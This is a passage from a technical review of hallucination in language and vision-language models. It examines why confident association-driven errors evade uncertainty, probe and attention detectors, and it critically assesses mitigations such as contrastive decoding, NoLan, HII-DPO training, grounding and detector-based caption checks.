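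In the missing-image studies, a model had no obvious reward for diagnosing melanoma in a photograph it never received, so a wish to please poorly explains that choice of disease. But training on questions that always came with a suitable image made Qwen2.5-VL-7B far more likely to answer without one. Invented tool results may have a similar mixture of causes, though the balance could differ for agents because developers often train them directly on whether a task succeeds.

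## Can confidence or internal signals expose these errors?

A false sink in a caption or a false birthplace in an answer is harder to check for than a missing attachment, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the model itself. Most of their detectors look for uncertainty, because a model that is guessing tends to spread its probability over several answers. Some calculate the *entropy* of the next word,

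H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

which is zero when the model is certain of one word and grows as the probability spreads. Others ask the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, or ask the model to rate its own confidence.

These methods work when false answers are less probable than true ones, but a strong association makes a false answer probable. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to a birthplace it has memorised, a surprise (−log p) of 0.01. If it has never read about a person and 100 cities are equally likely, its best guess has a probability of 1% and a surprise of 4.6, which is easy to detect. But if nine in ten people with that person's surname come from one city, the guess has a probability of about 90% and a surprise of 0.1. Ordinary variation between questions can easily hide the difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

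### Twenty thousand invented people

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by inventing 20,000 people, which let them set the strength of the association. Each person had a date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise, the researchers drew the attribute at random from all possible values. A surname is therefore uninformative at ρ = 0 and predicts the attribute about nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9.

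They trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, using 50 templates for each person, and then on questions and answers about half of them. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of people who didn't exist, whom they created by changing middle names. The researchers tested how well detectors could separate the two groups. The detectors were perplexity (a measure of the average surprise per token), two versions of entropy, a score based on attention, and linear probes.

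They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but all of them got worse as ρ rose, and most were of little use at ρ = 0.9. The detectors also got worse with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model that the researchers trained further on the invented people together with ordinary web text. The same was true when the association was with the wording of a question instead of a surname. When questions about people's professions usually followed one fixed template, perplexity's AUROC fell from nearly 100% to a much lower value.

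Since the researchers changed only ρ, the association must have caused the decline. But they counted every answer about a person outside the training data as a hallucination. At ρ = 0.9, a new member of this population would come from the surname's usual city about nine times in ten, so a confidence of 90% would be about right. The dim kitchen example had the same problem, since "sink" was the better guess but the caption presented it as an observation. A confidence score can't solve this because it measures how probable an answer is, not whether the model remembered or inferred it.

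The failure of the linear probes is more surprising, since a probe could in principle detect whether a name had appeared in the model's training data. One possible reason is that a model stores fewer facts about each person when the surname is enough to predict most of the answers. Its internal state would then be much the same whether or not the person appeared in that data.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

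Developers can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unknown people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones. The names in both groups followed the same distribution.

As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. A closer analysis of one medium-sized model found that it almost never gave wrong answers about known people. Nearly all of its lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know" instead. With a strong surname pattern, the model therefore declined some questions about known people and answered some about unknown people, as we would expect if it could no longer tell the two groups apart.

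Training a model to decline questions about one attribute, such as birth city, also didn't make it more likely to decline questions about the others. The researchers kept refusals at 12% of the fine-tuning data, so covering more attributes left fewer refusal examples for each.

Larger models did no better, and the paper describes such errors as "immune to model scaling". Its controlled experiments covered a tenfold range of sizes up to 1 billion parameters, far below the size of current commercial models. The training data for these models also covered only the invented people, so the models had no other facts from which to learn to detect gaps in their knowledge.

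### Questions sorted by shared Wikipedia articles

Wang and colleagues next tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. Since nobody can set ρ for a model that already exists, they estimated the strength of the association from Wikipedia. If A is the set of articles that mention the names and terms in the question, and B the set that mention those in the model's answer, the score is

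J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If A contains 100 articles, B contains 60 and 40 are in both, J is 40/120, or 0.33. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by score, from highest to lowest.

The models rated their confidence higher for answers with higher scores and repeated those answers more consistently over the ten tries. For the two smaller open models, the researchers could also test detectors that need token probabilities or internal states. All of these worked less well as the score rose, and in the highest group most were barely better than chance. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers had only the self-ratings and the agreement between answers.

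When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, the term "computer scientist" has a score of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the academy, about an eightfold difference. The right answer was probably in the model's training data, because Adve's Wikipedia article gives it.

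This is good evidence that detectors do worse where question and answer often appear together, but weaker evidence that misleading associations are the reason, because true answers also often appear with their questions. For example, "France" and "Paris" share many articles because Paris is the capital. If more of the answers in the highest group were right, the models should have been more confident there.

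That wouldn't explain why detectors had more trouble separating right answers from wrong ones, but near misses might. Suppose a question asks which album a band released in 1994, and the model names the band's 1996 album. Many articles mention both the band and the wrong album, and the model may have confused two facts it learned about the same band. The score also depends on fame. If a little-known scientist appears in 20 articles, all of which mention an organisation that appears in 10,000, J is only 0.002, although her name predicts the organisation perfectly.

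The researchers could learn more by comparing the wrong answer's score with the right answer's for every question, as they did for Adve. Even her case is less clear than it looks, because her own name also scores higher with the ACM (0.0006) than with the academy (0.0002). A direct test would be to remove the words "computer scientist" from the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Why a model that generalises will be confident

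Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. It represents each question as a point on a sphere, with +1 or −1 as the answer. In regions that together cover a share ρ of the sphere, the location almost settles the answer: 99% of the points in one region are +1, and 99% in another are −1. Everywhere else the answers are random, so a model can only memorise them. The model's output is a single number whose sign is the answer and whose size is its confidence, and the detector flags any answer with a confidence below a fixed threshold. The argument then runs as follows:

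1. A model that predicts new points well must output something close to the average answer in each region, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first region, −0.98 in the second and 0 elsewhere.
2. When the model meets a new point in one of the first two regions, its confidence is therefore close to 0.98, although it has never seen that point.
3. Any threshold below 0.98 lets the answer through.

A model could avoid this by memorising every training point and outputting zero everywhere else. Detection would then be trivial, but the model would have learned no pattern and couldn't answer anything new. The main theorem instead covers a model that fits all its training points exactly and still predicts new ones well. Wang and colleagues consider such a model similar to a language model, which has to memorise facts as well as learn patterns.

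The proof concerns kernel regression, which predicts an answer from a point's similarity to the training points. Extremely wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions, but language models of a practical size may not. The proof also applies only to detectors that use the output alone, not to those that read internal states or compare an answer with a document. As in the experiments, every answer about a new point counts as a hallucination, even though 99% of those answers in the two patterned regions would be right. The theorem therefore shows that confidence can't separate inference from memory, but confidence might still help separate right answers from wrong ones in general, although a fixed threshold would miss the 1% of exceptions.

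### Attention to the image

A detector has more evidence to check a caption against than an answer about an unfamiliar person, because the image is in the model's input. Linear probes could detect that a rectangle covered a dog, even in many cases where the model reported a dog. A detector might therefore check how the model used the image when it wrote an object's name.

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, measure how widely the model's attention spreads at that moment. A separate model divides the photograph into classes such as sofa, dog and floor. The researchers add up the attention on each class and calculate

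SAE = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log |C|,

where p(c) is the share of attention on class c and |C| is the number of classes. SAE is 0 if all the attention falls on one class and 1 if it is spread evenly. They multiply 1 − SAE by the total attention to the image, so that an object scores well only if the attention is both strong and focused. On 1,000 random MSCOCO photographs, the AUROC was 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 75.7% for the 13B version. The best earlier method scored 74.9% and 74.7%, so the gain was small.

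An association could easily mislead this detector. If a model attends closely to a bare counter while it writes "sink", its attention is strong but focused on the wrong thing. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that real and invented objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle and late layers. According to Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, an invented object can also have weak links to many parts of the picture. A detector that scores the image as a whole adds these links together, and the total can make the object seem real.

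In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that attention also depends on where a word comes in the caption. Real objects received more attention than invented ones overall, but among objects at the same position, invented ones usually received as much or more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined. For example, average attention might be 0.20 for real objects and 0.22 for invented ones early in a caption, and 0.10 and 0.12 later on. If 80% of real objects but 20% of invented ones came early, the overall averages would be 0.18 for real objects and 0.14 for invented ones.

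HaloProbe, their detector, therefore makes two estimates of the probability that an object is real. One, g, uses only the object's position and how often the caption repeats it. The other, f, uses the attention in each layer and head and the model's confidence. The researchers train f on data balanced so that position and repetition give nothing away. They combine the two as

p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)).

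HaloProbe correctly classified 90.0% of the objects in LLaVA's captions as real or invented, with an AUROC of 93.5%. About 84% of the objects were real, so calling every object real would have been right about 84% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that HaloProbe wrongly flagged about 4% of real objects and missed about 40% of invented ones.

Much of HaloProbe's success comes from position and repetition. When it was used to remove invented objects, 19.4% of captions still contained one, averaged over three ways of using it. The figure was 36.1% without position and repetition, and 22.0% without the detailed attention data. HaloProbe can therefore miss an association-driven error that comes early in the caption. With g = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the combined probability is 79%, so HaloProbe would accept the object even though the internal signals suggest that it is absent.

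### Separating the picture's support from the text's

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisER* that most detectors measure how strongly a model supports an object but not where that support comes from. An absent toothbrush may get strong support because the model associates toothbrushes with bathrooms or because the caption has already mentioned a sink.

Their detector, VisER, combines two scores. *Visual evidence* starts from how well the object fits the overall context. It then multiplies this by a factor that depends on how strongly the image patches point to that particular object, according to the logit lens. *Visual reliance* compares the support from the image with the support from the text:

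VR = S(image) / (S(image) + S(text)),

where S(text) is the average similarity between the object's name and up to ten of the most similar words already in the caption. In a bathroom photograph, an invented toothbrush had a low reliance score. In a photograph of a skateboarder, invented skis had a high one, because the poles and the person's movement suggested skiing, but little in the image pointed to skis themselves.

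The table gives the average AUROC for four open models on two collections of photographs, as Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured it.

| Signal | MSCOCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next word | 60.3% | 57.4% |
| Probability of the object's name | 63.0% | 58.4% |
| Attention to the image | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Attention to earlier words in the caption | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Similarity to the whole scene and to parts of the image (GLSim) | 81.3% | 80.8% |
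| VisER | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Uncertainty was by far the weakest signal, as we would expect if many invented objects are confident errors. VisER also worked on newer models, with an AUROC of 82.5% for InternVL3 and 80.1% for Qwen2.5-VL. It did better than asking the model about its own caption. On equal numbers of real and invented objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Is there a ... in the image?" correctly 67.8% of the time, while VisER was right 78.7% of the time. HaloProbe's higher AUROC isn't comparable with these figures, because HaloProbe learns from labelled examples and counts every mention of an object, including repeats, which are mostly of real objects. VisER scores only the first mention.

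Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also calculated VisER's scores with a blank image in place of the photograph. The AUROC fell from 86.2% to 71.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 83.8% to 61.9% for the 13B version. The drop confirms that VisER uses the picture. But a detector that relied only on the picture would have fallen to 50%, whereas VisER kept 59% of its advantage over chance for the 7B model and 35% for the 13B model. An object's position in the caption may partly explain this. As a caption gets longer, it contains more words that could resemble the object's name, so the text score tends to rise towards the end, where most invented objects appear.

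### Comparing runs with and without the image

Another way to find ungrounded answers is to run the model twice, with and without the image. *Mirage Probes*, from June 2026, labels an answer "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage" if the model then says it can't tell. To keep the wording from revealing the label, the paper rephrases each question four times and looks for pairs of versions about the same image that got different labels.

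On these pairs, linear probes on the internal states of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL were right 57% to 81% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the part of the model. A classifier that used only the text of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. Probes on the difference between the states with and without the image were much more accurate, reaching 96% to 98% on questions about radiology images.

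The higher figures are less impressive than they look. In a non-mirage example, the model run without the image has just written that it can't see one, and the probe receives the difference between that run and the run with the image. The probe may only be detecting that one answer was a refusal, which anyone could learn by reading the answers. The mirage label is also a rough guide to grounding, because a model can read an X-ray correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

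The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other its internal state represents an image that doesn't exist. This is still a hypothesis, but the second kind would be a problem for any detector that treats internal signs of an object as visual evidence.

### Objects that belong in the scene

None of these studies reports separate results for invented objects that are strongly associated with the scene. Song, Zohrabi, Hasanebrahimi and their colleagues used random photographs and scored all the invented objects together, while *Mirage Probes* grouped its questions by benchmark. The evidence on association comes mainly from selected examples, such as VisER's toothbrush. In an example from *GLSim* (2025), a detector that considers only the whole scene could accept an absent dining table at a birthday party because the two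 often appear together.

A good overall score could hide poor results on these objects. AUROC averages over the invented objects, so if half of them are strongly associated with the scene and a detector ranks the other half perfectly, an overall AUROC of 85% means only 70% for the associated half. Researchers could apply Wang and colleagues' way of sorting answers here, grouping the invented objects by how often they appear with the other objects in the photograph. They could then compare each group with real objects that suit the scene equally well, because otherwise a detector could score well just by accepting common objects.

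Detectors might still work better on photographs than they did in the experiments with invented people, because a clear photograph of a bare counter contradicts "sink", while nothing in a question about a stranger contradicts the surname's usual city. But if the photograph is dim or the image encoder has learned the same association, the detector has little independent evidence. These detectors also need a model's internal states, which users of commercial models usually can't see.

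### How often models guess instead of declining

For closed models, outsiders can at least measure how often a model answers when it should have declined. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) designed a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that deducts points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

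This rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of late 2025. If each had failed to answer 400 questions correctly, Gemini would have given 352 wrong answers and Claude 192. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are not current.

Training a model to abstain doesn't necessarily remove confident errors, because it rewards the model for declining when an answer is unlikely to be right. Even with a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model that assigns 90% probability to an association-driven answer should still give it, and if that estimate is accurate, it will be wrong one time in ten. If the association makes the model overconfident, it will be wrong more often, and its estimate will still favor answering.

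A low hallucination rate would still limit how many such errors remain on this test, because every confident error counts as a wrong answer. But the rate isn't broken down by how strongly each question suggests a false answer, and a model can lower it by declining questions it would have answered correctly. The test covers facts recalled from training, so a low rate doesn't show that a model will avoid reporting a sink in a photograph of a kitchen without one.

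## Which methods tie reports back to the evidence, and what do they cost?

To stop a model from reporting a sink that isn't in the image, a developer can change how the model chooses words, how much attention it gives the image or what it learns in training. The developer can also check the finished text. Many of these methods lower the usual error scores, but some do so mainly by making the model say less or by changing how often it answers "yes" or "no".

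### Subtracting what the model expects

*Contrastive decoding* runs the model twice for every word, once with the photograph and once without it or with a degraded copy. It then gives each candidate word w the score

score(w) = z(w) + α × [z(w) − z₀(w)],

where z is the logit with the photograph, z₀ is the logit from the second run, and α is a weight, often 1. Suppose a model has written "A kitchen with a stove and a" about a photograph that shows a window but no sink. With made-up logits, the calculation is:

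| Word | Logit with the photograph | Logit without it | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| window | 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

If these were the only two words, the model would normally choose "sink" 60% of the time. After the correction, it would choose "window" 85% of the time.

The correction works here because the words "kitchen" and "stove" suggest a sink even without the photograph. It can backfire when the picture itself creates the expectation. If the question is only "Is there a sink in the image?", the second run contains no information about the room. Suppose "yes" and "no" have equal logits in that run, while in the first run the sight of a stove and a counter puts "yes" one logit ahead. Contrastive decoding would then double that lead to two logits, strengthening the association it was supposed to remove.

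Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), in 2023. Its second run adds random noise to the photograph, on the theory that a model will fall back on its expectations when it has little visual detail to use. Because subtraction can also promote absurd words, VCD considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's probability. According to *Mask What Matters*, later variants replace the noise with retrieved images, misleading instructions or altered versions of the model's own caption. CoDa applies the same idea to text by hiding one word of a question.

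### NoLan and its test of the image encoder

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, leave the photograph out of the second run altogether. One of their examples is a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, for which LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote "seven" whether or not it had the picture. The simpler version of their method, NoLan-Base, sets α to 1. NoLan-Plus adjusts it for each word:

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1].

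Here γ measures how much the photograph changes the model's probabilities. It is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the runs, so it is zero if the photograph makes no difference. The weight lies between 0.8 and 1.6 and is highest when the photograph has little effect. In practice it may vary less, since the paper's average divergences give a γ of 0.37 for wrong answers and 0.89 for right ones, which correspond to weights of 1.59 and 1.45.

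Ren, Yu and colleagues designed NoLan after concluding that object hallucinations come mainly from the language model rather than the image encoder. They took the random-set POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested CLIP, the source of its image encoder, on them. CLIP answered 83% correctly by comparing each photograph with the phrase "A photo of a ..." followed by the object's name.

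However, the published precision and recall imply that about 82% of these questions concerned objects that were present but that LLaVA had missed. CLIP recognised 98% of those but correctly rejected only about 15% of the objects that LLaVA had invented. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82% on the same questions. A stricter cut-off for CLIP's similarity score would have rejected more absent objects, but as it stands the test gives no reason to think that the encoder's output contained the information needed to correct LLaVA when it invented an object.

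In a second test, LLaVA's probabilities with and without the photograph were more alike for wrong answers (a divergence of 0.46 in one direction) than for right ones (1.20). This could mean that the language prior dominated when LLaVA was wrong. But LLaVA answered "yes" to about 48% of the questions without a photograph, so answers close to the text-only ones may just reflect uncertainty.

### Choosing the likelier answer

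On the adversarial POPE questions, NoLan-Plus raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.0% to 83.8%. The baseline used *sampling*, which draws each answer at random according to its probability and so adds avoidable errors. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigns "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about an absent cell phone, so sampling produces a false "yes" 8.8% of the time. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, would answer this question correctly every time without a second run.

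Yin and colleagues tested greedy decoding on the same adversarial questions. The table combines their results with NoLan's and gives error rates calculated from the published accuracy, precision, recall and share of "yes" answers.

| Method, with LLaVA-1.5-7B | Absent objects wrongly reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 14.8% | 27.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| VCD with greedy decoding | 21.2% | 15.0% |
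| NoLan-Plus | 9.1% | 23.7% |

NoLan-Plus and greedy decoding have almost the same error rates, and the formula probably explains why. If the text-only run is evenly split between "yes" and "no", a weight of 1 doubles the log odds from the run with the photograph, which raises a probability of 91% to 99%. Sampling then nearly always gives the answer greedy decoding would have given. The results come from two groups, so small differences in set-up could hide a real effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

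VCD more than doubled the share of absent objects that the model reported. Yin and colleagues found that noisy photographs make LLaVA answer "no" more often, so VCD, which subtracts the noisy run, pushes it towards "yes". This happened to help on questions about randomly chosen objects, because LLaVA had answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although "yes" was the right answer to half of them. VCD raised its accuracy on these questions from 87.1% to 88.6%. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.2%, while just adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question raised it to 90.2%.

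NoLan can shift the balance in the same direction. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newest model of that size in the paper, NoLan-Plus raised accuracy on the random set from 83.7% to 88.6%. The precision and recall imply that missed objects fell from 32% to 16%, while wrongly reported ones rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, or from about 8 to 96 of 1,500. Some users may accept more invented objects in exchange for fewer missed ones.

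Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether VCD and two similar methods target false answers. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had wrongly answered "yes", VCD pushed it further towards "yes" in 96.5% of cases. The average push was almost the same for wrong and right "yes" answers, at 3.3 and 3.6 logits. Adding the same constant for every question, with no second run, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods. The researchers chose the best constant using the test questions, which inflates its accuracy, but a constant contains no information about any photograph.

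Bendre and colleagues also found that a noisy photograph still gives the model much of the evidence about which objects are present, so VCD subtracts some of that evidence along with the expectations. NoLan avoids this problem by using no photograph in the second run, but they didn't test NoLan.

Captions are a better test, because a shift towards answering "yes" can't improve them. The table shows the share of captions in Bendre and colleagues' experiments that included an invented object.

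| Model | Sampling | VCD | Sampling with only the plausibility rule | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 57.2% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 28.8% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best for every model. The rule that excludes improbable words also did better alone than as part of VCD. Yin and colleagues found an invented object in 21.6% of captions produced with greedy decoding and 25.4% of those produced with VCD.

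Ren, Yu and colleagues didn't use CHAIR to measure invented objects in captions. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about images, NoLan-Plus reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 76% to 68%, again compared with sampling. NoLan-Plus took 0.63 seconds per token on their hardware, 37% longer than ordinary decoding, and needed almost no extra memory. VCD took 65% longer than ordinary decoding. A developer considering either method should first try greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation.

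### Giving the image more attention

Another method increases the image's influence inside the model. In an attention block, each position divides a total weight of 1 among itself and the positions before it. If the image patches have 20% of the weight and the text has 80%, doubling the image's weights and rescaling all the weights to total 1 gives the image 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%.

Pay Attention to Image (PAI), a method from 2024, similarly amplifies attention on image patches without extra training. It also subtracts the logits of a run without the image, so its results don't isolate the effect of attention. In NoLan's comparison, PAI with LLaVA-1.5 was 86.3% accurate on random POPE questions, compared with 83.3% for sampling. Yin and colleagues reported 87.1% for greedy decoding.

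With the usual question wording, NoLan-Plus has an F1 score of 85.4 on these questions, slightly below PAI's 85.9. The paper's comparison with PAI lists 86.7 for NoLan-Plus, but that number is probably in the wrong column, because it appears elsewhere in the paper as NoLan's average accuracy with a different wording. In a later comparison, *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists PAI's accuracy on adversarial questions as 79.2%, against 79.9% for the unmodified model. This comparison is rough because the PAI figure comes from another study.

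Increasing attention to the image is also unlikely to help much on its own, because it strengthens whatever the model infers from visible objects such as a bare counter and a stove. Earlier work found that real and invented objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle and late layers. More attention should help most when a model has stopped using the image, as may happen late in a long caption, and least when the model infers the absent object from what the image shows.

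### Training on photographs without the usual object

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, change the model itself. They train it on "hallucination-inducing images", which are photographs with a typical object covered up. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds an object such as a sink. A program covers it and runs the detector again, repeating this until the detector no longer finds the object.
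2. The model describes each altered photograph ten times. The researchers keep the photograph if at least five descriptions mention the covered object.
3. The model writes new descriptions sentence by sentence. The detector checks the objects in each sentence, and the program looks for two sentences that continue the same text, one accurate and one with an absent object.
4. The model learns to prefer the accurate sentence.

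The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β log [p(true)/p₀(true)] − β log [p(false)/p₀(false)]),

where p is a sentence's current probability, p₀ is its probability before training, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is 0.1 here. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. If the true sentence becomes twice as probable and the false one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.55. Since only the gap between the two ratios matters, the loss also falls if both sentences become less probable, as long as the false one falls further.

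To test for association, Yang and colleagues collected about 800 other photographs for which every model in a diverse set had mentioned the covered object in at least half of its descriptions. They also used Object HalBench, a standard captioning test, and MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | Descriptions that mention the covered object | Wrong "yes" when asked about it | Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object | MM-Vet score |
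|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.6% → 18.8% | 52.2% → 28.1% | 52.7% → 4.0% | 31.0 → 33.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.9% → 17.5% | 69.5% → 43.8% | 46.0% → 2.9% | 36.0 → 36.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.0% → 20.0% | 11.5% → 9.0% | 14.3% → 4.2% | 62.7 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0% → 17.4% | 3.6% → 2.2% | 15.0% → 2.8% | 72.0 → 69.8 |

These reductions are much larger than any decoding method achieved, and the trained model needs no second run. Scores on general tests fell slightly. The starting rates in the second column are high partly because of how the researchers chose the photographs.

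Covering typical objects seems to matter less for ordinary captions than for the test on photographs with a typical object covered. When the researchers covered randomly chosen objects instead and kept everything else the same, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object still fell from 52.7% to 9.3%, which is 89% of the reduction from covering typical objects. On the test with covered typical objects, random covering achieved 63% of the reduction. Most of the gain in ordinary captions therefore came from training on sentences that a detector had checked, regardless of which object was covered.

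The paper gives no figures for caption length or for real objects left out, so part of the improvement could come from saying less, as in Lee's experiments. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA's original description has 91 words and mentions a park, a bench and a person. After training, its description has 58 words and describes a tree trunk surrounded by black. The new description is more faithful to the altered picture, but its shorter length suggests that training may also have made the model say less.

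The researchers also tried a variant that trains the model to assign a lower probability to a description when an object in its photograph is covered. Combined with SENTINEL, an earlier preference-training method, this variant cut the Object HalBench figure to 1.5%. But accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images, was 77.0%, compared with 78.4% for SENTINEL alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the variant also penalises the parts of the description that are still true, which makes models brief and cautious.

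Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the covered object in 47% of its descriptions but wrongly confirmed it only 3.6% of the time when asked directly. A simple repair might therefore be to ask the model about each object it has just mentioned. However, it might also deny real objects, since its sampled answers missed 32% of the present objects on random POPE questions.

### Does learning where objects are help?

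A model that has to give each object's location might be less likely to mention one that isn't there. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested this by training vision-language models built on three language models, with and without two extra tasks. One task was to convert descriptions into box coordinates and coordinates into descriptions, and the other was to write captions with coordinates next to each object.

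The training taught the models to locate objects but barely changed how often their captions named absent ones. Without the extra tasks, 12.4% of the objects in the Vicuna-based model's captions were absent on Objects365, a collection with 365 object classes. With both tasks, the figure was 12.6%. It fell from 13.0% to 12.3% for Phi-3 and from 14.5% to 12.5% for Llama-3. Results on yes-or-no questions were mixed.

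Asking the trained models to include coordinates in their captions helped slightly. For the Vicuna model, the share of absent objects fell by another 1.1 points, but the share of objects in the photographs that the captions covered fell by 3.4 points. In one example, the model invented a woman and drew a box for her. In another, it put a box around a rhino and called it an elephant. A model can generate plausible coordinates the same way it generates a plausible noun, so coordinates from the model that wrote the caption aren't independent evidence.

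Geigle and colleagues used small models, short captions and less training data than most developers use, and they acknowledge that larger-scale training might work better. Their results still show that better localisation doesn't automatically make captions more faithful. HII-DPO had a much larger effect, possibly because it penalises false sentences directly.

### Checking a caption with a detector

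A separate object detector can check each object named in a caption after the model finishes writing it. Ren, Gao and colleagues' method extracts the object names and sends the detector, OWL-ViT, four queries for each one. For a sink, these are "sink", "a photo of sink", "an image containing sink" and "sink in the scene". The detector returns boxes and matching scores for each query.

The average of the four top scores, S₁, measures how well something in the photograph matches the word. A second score measures whether the queries agree on where it is:

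S₂ = ρ × u × d.

To calculate it, the method finds the largest group of top boxes that overlap. ρ is the share of the four queries whose top boxes are in this group, and u is the average overlap between those boxes. d measures how far the best box beats the second-best one and is 0.5 if they are tied. The final score is √(S₁ × S₂), and the program removes or rewords mentions of any object that scores below a threshold.

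Suppose a real sink has an average matching score of 0.40, with all four boxes in nearly the same place (u = 0.9) and a clear winner (d = 0.86). Its final score is √(0.40 × 0.77), or 0.56. An absent sink might have a matching score of 0.30, with only two queries in agreement, a looser overlap of 0.6 and a tie between boxes. Its final score is √(0.30 × 0.15), or 0.21. The location check widens the gap from 0.10 in the matching scores to 0.35 in the final scores. It wouldn't help with a steel tray that looks like a sink, because all four queries could select the same tray by a clear margin.

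On 500 MSCOCO photographs, this check cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. The share fell from 60.0% to 36.0% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 32.0% to 19.4% for MiniGPT-4. Ren, Gao and colleagues also compared their method with removing objects at random, and they report that its advantage comes from which objects it removes, not just from shorter captions.

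The increase in missed objects is clearest when the method adjusts yes-or-no answers. With the check, LLaVA's average accuracy over three collections of photographs rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on adversarial questions but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on random ones. The published F1 scores imply that the share of absent objects it wrongly reported on adversarial questions fell from about 31% to 14%, while the share of present objects it recognized fell from about 91% to 80%. The check also needs four detector queries per object.

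Detectors can also learn associations from images. For absent objects in ORIC that suited the scene, Grounding DINO's error rate was 47.0% and GPT-5's was 15.6%. If their errors were independent, using Grounding DINO to check GPT-5's "yes" answers would cut GPT-5's error rate to about 7%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since an object that resembles the absent one can mislead both models.

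### Quotations and claim checks for text

For text, the simplest check is to require a quotation for every statement. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, which rules out invented quotations with very little computation. In the earlier example of a French athlete's biography under a Japanese name, a summariser would find no sentence to quote for "born in Tokyo". PEGASUS's low rate of nationality errors also suggests that staying close to the source helps.

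A real quotation may still fail to support the statement next to it. A summary of a patient's notes could say that the patient takes the usual drug and quote a line in which the doctor only considers prescribing it. Quotations also work poorly for statements that depend on the whole document, such as "the notes mention no allergies". Citing a page or paragraph has the same weaknesses, and the reader also has to find the relevant words.

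Claim-by-claim verification addresses the first problem. A program splits the summary into single claims, finds the relevant passages for each, and uses a second model to check whether the passages support the claim. For example, "Born in Tokyo to a Japanese father" becomes one claim about a birthplace and another about a father's nationality. Checking them separately keeps an unsupported claim from being missed because it shares a sentence with a well-supported one.

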